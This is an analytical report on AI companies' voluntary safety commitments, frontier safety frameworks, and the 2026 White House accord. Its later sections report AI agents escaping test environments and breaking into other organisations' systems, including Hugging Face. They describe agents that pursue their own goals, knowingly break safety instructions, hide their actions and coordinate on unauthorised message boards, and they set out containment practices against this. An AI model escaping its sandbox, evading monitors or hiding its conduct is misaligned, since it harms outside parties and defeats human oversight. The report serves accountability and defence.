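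The evidence of non-compliance is strongest where companies had promised to publish something. They made such promises in the sixth commitment, on public reporting, and in the first, where they agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, although the researchers write that only the sixth included one. If a model was in scope, a company that published nothing on these subjects failed to keep its commitment. Anthropic earned all seven points for public reporting and Apple earned one.

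The uncertainty over scope complicates even this assessment. The researchers assessed Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model. On one reading of the text Microsoft signed, it didn't have to publish anything about Phi-4 because the model was not ahead of the industry.

Scores based on disclosure can also be too generous. All 16 companies got a point for joining a consortium run by NIST's AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared anything there. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to credit helpful steps even when a company also did something that undermined them.

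### What had improved after a year

Journalists could ask about things companies had not published. In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, a summary of Heikkilä's article, reports that companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, though it was unclear what the commitments had changed. Wang and colleagues add that Heikkilä found investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting, which broadly match the weak areas in their own results.

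Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, saw some good practices but thought the companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI (Hindi, 2024, *Hickok*).

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, thought most were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to find flaws, but their programmes excluded *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Because the White House hadn't defined which flaws should qualify, even a programme with large exclusions arguably complied.

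Stein-Perlman also pointed out that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for third-party reporting, saying it had expanded the programme to include such problems. OpenAI may have changed its rules later in 2024, but the researchers cite its original 2023 announcement. A company's description of its own programme may not be enough to establish what it covers.

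The commitments are so vague that some accusations are impossible to resolve. Transformer repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week, and that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. This is worrying if true, but the commitments set no minimum period for testing, so OpenAI could have tested badly and still kept them. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, pointed out that outsiders didn't know exactly what companies were testing for or what they had found.

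By November 2024, the companies were telling the public that they were working to fulfil the commitments, while former employees and board members were warning lawmakers (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*).

### Whether the pledge caused the good behaviour

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those who joined in September. Wang and colleagues think the first group more likely did better because its business practices already suited the commitments than because it had more time to improve. Both groups had at least 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

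Inflection's score suggests that the kind of company matters more than when it signed, though one exception can't prove much. Inflection signed in July 2023 and scored 36.7%, the same as four of the September signatories. The other six July signatories all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74.4%, while the ten companies outside the forum averaged 40.7%. Membership earned each of the six two points for information sharing, but that explains at most a fifth of the gap. The six are mostly large developers with research staff who already published safety work.

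There are other signs that companies had promised to do what they were already doing. *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the signatories would have red-teamed their models anyway. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news item on the first announcement, says much the same about most of the commitments. Wang and colleagues also searched for evidence dating back to the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed. Two of Meta's 20 points rest on documents from 2022, about a climate project and a course in deep learning, so the commitments can't have prompted those activities.

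Measuring the pledge's effect would require scoring the same companies before July 2023 and comparing their progress with that of similar companies that did not sign. Without that comparison, OpenAI's score of 83% shows that its published practices mostly matched the commitments by the end of 2024, but not that the commitments changed them. The pledge may still have discouraged companies from abandoning practices they already had, which would not raise their scores.

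### Better commitments

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that seek such promises in future:

- Be precise: state the goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- Match the promise to the company: a business that only uses other companies' models should not make the same promises about weight security as one that trains its own.
- Make public verification possible: for example, require a report six months after signing that explains what the company did about each commitment.

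The researchers point to two precedents. In the White House's 2024 commitments on sexual abuse imagery, Meta and Microsoft made different promises that reflected the platforms they run. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, though the researchers caution that the page doesn't prove Anthropic met their standard or the White House's.

The recommendation on reporting would do the most to distinguish non-disclosure from non-compliance. If a company had promised to report on every commitment, a blank entry would be a breach in itself. But a company's report on its own conduct would still need checking, and checks on weight security would probably have to be confidential. An independent auditor could inspect the defences and publish only a verdict.

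More precise commitments would also go out of date sooner, though a government could limit the problem by setting a revision date when it asks companies to sign. The 2023 commitments have no revision date. They survived Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order, but even if the recommendations were adopted, nobody would have the power to penalise a company that broke its commitments.

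## Safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves

Under the White House commitments, companies promised to test their most powerful models, but nobody settled which test result should stop a release. Some companies answer that question in a frontier safety framework, a document setting out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published theirs by May 2024, when a larger group of companies promised to do the same, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records.

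### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China among the signatories. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

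According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the announcement, each company agreed to publish a framework and define thresholds for risks it considered intolerable. Total Telecom reported that the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. On paper, this goes well beyond the White House commitments because it is a promise to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

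The promise to publish is much easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 companies had kept it and six had not. It put IBM and Samsung in neither group, although both had signed.

| Company | When it published a framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Before the Seoul summit |
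| Meta | By April 2025 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | By the end of 2025 |
| 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Not when Stelling and colleagues checked |

The last row shows clear non-compliance. A third of these 18 companies had not even written a framework, which takes less effort than following one. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's main developers, neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

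### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example still in use. In May 2026, the company called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and published a separate document for new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI limits the framework to "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For cybersecurity, the process runs as follows:

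1. Threshold: OpenAI defines two levels. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate an entire cyberattack against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks for them, without human help.
2. Test: staff run automated tests during development and before release. Experts carry out slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things.
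3. Safeguard: a High model needs protection against theft, and protection against misuse before outsiders can use it. At Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.
4. Decision: a group of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

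This is far more precise than NIST's advice to set "specific criteria" for deactivating a system. A company that publishes a framework like this tells the public in advance what would make it stop.

OpenAI came close to that point in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Without the framework, the public might not have had this early warning. OpenAI had released models under the Astra name by November. The framework permits this if OpenAI's own leaders decide either that further tests show a model falls short of Critical or that the company has specified good enough safeguards.

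Some thresholds are also much harder to measure than others. A model counts as Critical for self-improvement if, for several months, it speeds up AI research enough that a "generational" improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A 2026 critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI has not defined "generational improvement" or "several months". It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in which no outside evaluator had tested GPT-5.5. It proposes that OpenAI instead halt when METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. That rule would be clearer, but it would still be hard to apply because METR has difficulty building tasks long enough to test the newest models.

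### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who did the work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, graded all 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and divided them into four equally weighted areas:

- Identification: how the company finds risks, including ones nobody has listed yet.
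- Analysis: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that it had reached the limit.
- Treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they work.
- Governance: who decides, who can object and who audits the result.

Each company receives a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. To score well on risk tolerance, for instance, a company would have to state the maximum harm it is willing to risk, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological attack. Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance.

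| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
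| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The scores are very low, but the standard is deliberately demanding, and nuclear engineers have had decades to develop theirs. It is more useful to compare the scores with 54%, which a hypothetical company would get by copying the best provision from its peers on every criterion. The median company scored 18%, a third of that. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting provisions their peers already have.

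The ranking is less reliable than the overall level of the scores. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. They put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counted other safety work. Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of each framework, so a company could score well without following its framework.

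The findings on oversight matter most for enforcement. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Most hedged their commitments to pause development. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own staff than as a way for outsiders to hold the company to account.

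Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim about OpenAI in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance analysis, which separates what a document requires from what it only encourages or allows. A company may do everything its framework encourages, but the public can't rely on it to do so.

### What happened under competition

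Companies have revised their frameworks several times while competing to release stronger models. The table lists the main changes and one release that conflicted with a framework.

| Date | Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Announced that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The risks might change because of what other developers release |
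| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its next level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Models at that level did not create risks that warranted it |
| July 2025 | xAI | Released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's test results | None that Stelling and colleagues report |
| August 2025 | xAI | Dropped numerical thresholds and a promise of external testing | No clear reason |
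| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models | No clear reason |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | One company's pause could leave the world less safe |

xAI's conduct is the clearest breach. It had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, and then released Grok 4 without doing so. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's cyber capabilities exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft. The final version, published a month after the release, no longer contained those thresholds. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances with a statement that xAI "may" do so.

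Google DeepMind's changes were less dramatic but similar. One threshold had originally referred to a model that could accelerate AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company honestly decided its old number was wrong or loosened a rule because it had become inconvenient.

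#### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions to the clause. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause.

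Meta and Anthropic have comparable provisions. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) stated in a footnote that the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

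These clauses are defensible because a careful company reduces the danger very little by withholding a dangerous capability that a careless one already offers. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But each company measures itself against the others, so if one lowers its standards, the rest can lower theirs without breaking a promise, and the careful companies' frameworks then depend on how the least careful company behaves.

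#### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic built its original policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. Under the 2025 version, if a model in training matched the capabilities of one that needed ASL-3 security, and Anthropic didn't yet have that security, the company would pause training until it was in place. In an extreme case, it would delete the model's weights.

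The policy did have an effect. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced ASL-3 safeguards, including software that blocks requests related to biological and chemical weapons. It credits the policy with making its staff build them. But it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month. It explained that a large number of people misusing a model posed more danger than the few employees capable of stealing one. The explanation is plausible, but it would have been more reassuring if Anthropic had published it long before it needed to meet the standard.

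In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the unconditional pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Its tests could not establish whether some models had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which meant it could no longer show that the risk was low, but they did not prove that the risk was high either.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were not going to impose the same safeguards on everyone.
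- One company might find the highest levels impossible to reach alone. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a model that could automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match their precautions or delay until it can. If a capable rival has weak safeguards, which is when commercial pressure is greatest, Anthropic does not promise to delay, although it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic wrote that it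 had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful companies carried on.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. Strictly speaking, Anthropic amended them. The old policy allowed the board to approve changes, and Anthropic published its reasons, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done. Still, a promise to stop is valuable only if it holds when stopping becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise partly because it expected stopping to become expensive.

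The new version is stricter in other ways. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Any outside reviewers it uses may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information. No company had promised to allow this when Stelling and colleagues did their grading.

Anthropic's experience is also an unusually clear example of the difference between lag and non-compliance. It revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026, all within the 866 days that NIST took to follow its generative AI profile with a new draft framework. Companies can plainly update their own rules faster than an agency can, but their tests still fell behind. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of biological risk, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company that can revise its rules quickly can also avoid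 non-compliance by changing a rule before it has to follow it.

### A game with two firms

A simple game shows why a company might abandon a precaution that it sincerely supports. Two firms are each about to release a model, and each can test it thoroughly or rush it out. The payoffs below are invented and represent everything a firm cares about, including profit and safety.

| | Firm B tests | Firm B rushes |
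|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing. Whatever B does, A does better by rushing, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both rush and get 2 although both would have preferred to test and get 3.

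Suppose both firms sign a pledge to test, with no penalty for breaking it. Every number in the table stays the same, so both still rush. A pledge could matter if a firm would lose customers or staff by breaking it, but that loss would be a non-legal penalty.

Suppose a regulator always catches a firm that rushes and fines it *p*. A firm that rushes alone now gets 4 − *p*, and if both rush, each gets 2 − *p*. Testing is better in the first case if 3 > 4 − *p* and in the second if 1 > 2 − *p*, so in both cases the fine must be greater than 1. With a fine of 1.5, for example, a firm that rushes alone gets 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get by testing. Both firms therefore test, neither pays the fine, and each gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get without the fine. This helps to explain why a company might ask for regulation that restricts it.

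The fine has to be larger if the regulator sometimes misses a breach. If it catches one in four, a firm that maximizes its average payoff will test only if the fine is above 4. The game also assumes that the required test is still worth running.

### When verification may be enough

The need for a penalty depends on the payoff of 4 for rushing alone. A firm that worries about a catastrophe or a scandal that would damage the whole industry might value rushing alone at only 2.5. It would then prefer to test if the other firm tests, and would rush only if it feared that the other firm would rush.

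Let *r* be the probability A assigns to B testing. Testing gives A an average of 3*r* + 1(1 − *r*), and rushing gives it 2.5*r* + 2(1 − *r*). Testing is better when *r* is greater than two-thirds. An inspector who could convince each firm that the other was testing would be enough for both to test, without any fines.

Verification could help even with the original payoffs, because companies release one model after another. Suppose each firm tests until it sees the other rush, and rushes from then on. A firm that rushes first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. If it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before, it gains nothing overall by rushing first. But the threat works only if the firms can see what their rivals are doing. OpenAI's clause about rivals could serve as a mild threat of this kind, but carrying it out would mean a less careful release, which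 would be bad for everyone else.

The realistic payoffs are hard to determine. Public statements are weak evidence. Anthropic's promise to match the precautions of careful competitors fits a preference for mutual restraint, but a firm that planned to rush would also want its rival to believe it had that preference. More competitors also make the problem harder. If A has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of testing, the chance that all four test is only about 66%. That is just short of the two-thirds that A needs if a single rusher is enough to leave it behind.

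### Why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down

US antitrust law may prevent the obvious solution, which is for the companies to agree to release better products more slowly. The law restricts agreements between competitors, and this one closely resembles the kind it forbids.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down for the sake of safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

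*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies agreed to make slower progress than competition would have produced, and that this reduces the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

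These are allegations, and four executives' public support for an idea is weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract would be. But the plaintiffs have identified a real difficulty, because two firms that fix prices face the same game as the two firms above. Each would earn more if both kept prices high, and each is tempted to undercut the other. Antitrust law preserves that temptation because customers benefit when firms undercut each other. The payoffs in the table leave out customers and everyone else, so they can't show whether an agreement protects the public or exploits it. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that letting private agreements between profit-seeking companies control AI safety would be dangerous.

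Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, safety discussions between the companies, and he sought a narrow antitrust waiver for that purpose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. That is true of anything a company can do alone, such as testing its own models and admitting outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to do. A joint commitment to delay releases is legally riskier.

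A waiver would make it safer for the companies to talk, but it would not change what each gains from rushing or holding back. If they prefer mutual restraint, they could use the talks to arrange inspections and might need nothing more. If each would still rather rush while the others hold back, they would also need a penalty, which a government can impose without their agreement.

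## The 2026 agent breaches and the White House accord that followed

In mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their test environments. Some of the agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. In the best-known case, agents hacked Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and data, between May and July during a test that OpenAI had started (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then accessed other parties' systems (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

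Testing, which the voluntary frameworks treat as a precaution, caused the damage in this case. A rule that takes effect only when a company releases a model might not have applied.

*OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in late August that OpenAI had called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" to the world. OpenAI also warned about Astra's cyber capabilities that month.

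### Whether the guidance was missing or ignored

The most prominent outside assessment came from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach. The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that permits it, and that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

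The panel offered two explanations, which correspond roughly to non-compliance and lag. The immediate lesson, it wrote, was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". NIST, among others, had been publishing advice on these practices for years. A company that leaves a test environment poorly sealed has failed to apply existing guidance, and a new edition would not help much.

The panel's more serious worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, safeguards that work today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. Guidance that lags behind agents' abilities in this way is much harder to fix than a missing paragraph in a NIST profile, because nobody yet knows what the replacement should contain.

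*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, OpenAI's problem was not a lack of warnings, although warnings can be vague and every large company receives some that turn out to be wrong.

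Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the breach mainly as a failure to align a model, when it was a failure of corporate oversight. They fear that this makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery and pushes aside corporate liability, a remedy with a long record. The objection is slightly unfair to the panel, which did describe the security lapse as the immediate lesson. Their case for liability is stronger, because a secure test environment would protect outsiders whatever the agent's goals were, and a company that has to pay for the damage has a reason to secure it. Liability would do less about agents that can escape any test environment their developers know how to build.

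### What followed

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May to July | Agents under evaluation at OpenAI breach Hugging Face |
| By 6 August | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents |
| By 10 September | Anthropic discloses a further incident |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief |
| 29 September | Six companies and President Trump sign the White House accord |
| October | NIST and two security agencies publish incident practices |
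| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR staff are working inside the company |
| Mid-November | OpenAI announces four embedded assessors |

None of the responses in the table is a penalty. The companies chose to sign the accord and admit the evaluators, and the agencies' practices are voluntary. It is less clear whether the disclosures were voluntary, because California already required large developers to report some incidents to the state. Attempts at compulsion have come from elsewhere. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, Florida has gone to court, and senators raised bills on the day of the signing.

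OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reports. The delay is a real cost, though OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors were evidently not put off Anthropic either. Its listing in November was the largest on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Many things affect a share price, but a company would not conclude from these two examples that a breach is commercially ruinous.

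### What the companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Trump signed it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. All six companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 White House commitments. Microsoft and Amazon signed those commitments but not the accord.

The fullest account of the text is webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI. The accord has four layers:

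- Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- Internal review: a team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- External assessment: an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
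- Board oversight: an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. This is a sensible way to keep the standards current, since six companies can revise a shared practice faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But it also requires competitors to meet regularly, and the accord came less than two weeks after chatbot subscribers sued four of them over an alleged agreement to slow down. Agreeing on how to test a model is probably much safer legally than agreeing on when to release it, but the president's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law.

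Press reports differ on how binding the accord is. ANI wrote that companies "must" implement the layers and that the document "mandates" them, but those are the agency's own words. Mascellino wrote that companies "should" establish them and that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. "Should" fits the rest of the text better. The companies acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which suggests that the steps were not already compulsory. The last sentence that ANI quotes nevertheless ends with the assurance that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

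### The accord and the four parts of enforcement

| Part of enforcement | What the accord provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A stated duty | Four layers, each with a clear purpose | Deadlines, and any standard for how strict the controls should be |
| Detection | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | Any requirement to publish what they find |
| A body with power to act | A committee of the company's own board | Any role for a regulator or another outside body |
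| A consequence | None, apart from damage to the company's reputation | A penalty |

It would be hard to prove that a signatory had broken its duty not to let models hack other systems, because each company promises only to implement "robust internal controls", and "robust" is not defined. The duty looks like the most precise one, since a victim would know when a hack had happened. But after another incident like the one at Hugging Face, a signatory could argue that its controls had been robust and that the agent had got past them anyway.

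The outside assessment has a similar weakness. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a developer plans to review one in every thousand of its agents' test runs. An auditor could confirm that staff reviewed that share and give the company a clean report, even if the other 999 included a break-in. To be useful, the assessment would also have to cover whether the plan was good enough. Nothing in the four layers requires that, though an auditor could do it if the company agreed.

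Compared with the accord, the 2023 pledge covered far more subjects and committed companies to publishing reports on their models, but it did not provide for audits of a company's controls or for board oversight.

That makes the accord narrower but better targeted. It deals mostly with governance, where Stelling and colleagues had scored Nvidia, xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind below 25%. If those four companies adopted all the layers, their oversight would improve a great deal, at least on paper.

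The accord imposes no fine, so it doesn't change what each firm gains by rushing in the two-firm game from the previous section. It could still help firms that would hold back if they knew their rivals were doing the same. But those firms would need to see one another's results, and under the accord the auditor's report goes to the company's own board.

### What supporters and critics made of it

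Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a commercial case for it, arguing that companies earn trust through safety. Amodei, who had called less than three weeks earlier for the industry to slow down, disagreed with Sacks from the first day about whether the accord was enough. He told reporters that it was only "a start".

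*Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of press coverage, summarises Newsweek's scornful commentary as saying that AI cannot conceive of morality, and that morality is perhaps the last thing people associate with corporate boardrooms. The accord is meant to bind companies, not models, so whether AI can conceive of morality is irrelevant. The doubt about boardrooms is more relevant, because the accord gives the final say to a committee of the board. Directors of an American company generally owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They will often want to prevent a scandal, but they may also prefer that the public never hears of a near miss.

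Huang's argument deserves more credit than the critics gave it. A developer whose agents break into other companies' systems will have trouble selling agents to those companies, so the signatories have a selfish reason to build good controls against hacking. That incentive is weaker for risks that customers do not notice or bear, and, like any reputational penalty, it depends on outsiders finding out.

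### The October incident practices

In October 2026, NIST published guidance on this kind of incident jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

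| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Check and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
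| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Share information publicly |

The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An agent that broke out of a test to reach another company's server, without anyone telling it to, would cause a control incident. If staff found an open route out of the test environment just before the agent would have used it, that would be a near miss. The email assistant in the section on NIST would not cause a control incident by obeying instructions that a stranger had hidden in a message, because the stranger directed its actions.

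Under the advice on technical controls, an agent should have access only to the information and tools its task needs. It should reach the network only through a monitored gateway and, where possible, connect only to approved addresses. Developers should find and block ways an agent could copy model weights or keep itself running unnoticed. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit any mistakes in the setup, and have a quick way to shut the agents down.

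The agencies advise developers to confine communication between agents to intended channels, so that the agents cannot coordinate without permission. This advice matches what was known about the summer's events. OpenAI had revealed that unauthorised message boards were central to the Hugging Face breach, as Muncaster reported.

This guidance fills much of the gap on agents in NIST's generative AI profile. It also came out quickly, taking about three months, from the end of July to October. That is less than METR's latest estimate of how long models' time horizons take to double.

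The speed is a little less impressive than it looks, because the agencies built the practices on existing cybersecurity guidance, including NIST's own. NIST had also held its workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May, with harms from a system's unintended actions on the agenda. The workshop's findings came out 172 days later, after the joint practices. Still, the episode is good evidence that voluntary guidance need not trail the technology by years. It is weaker evidence that guidance can arrive in time, since the agents had already reached Hugging Face.

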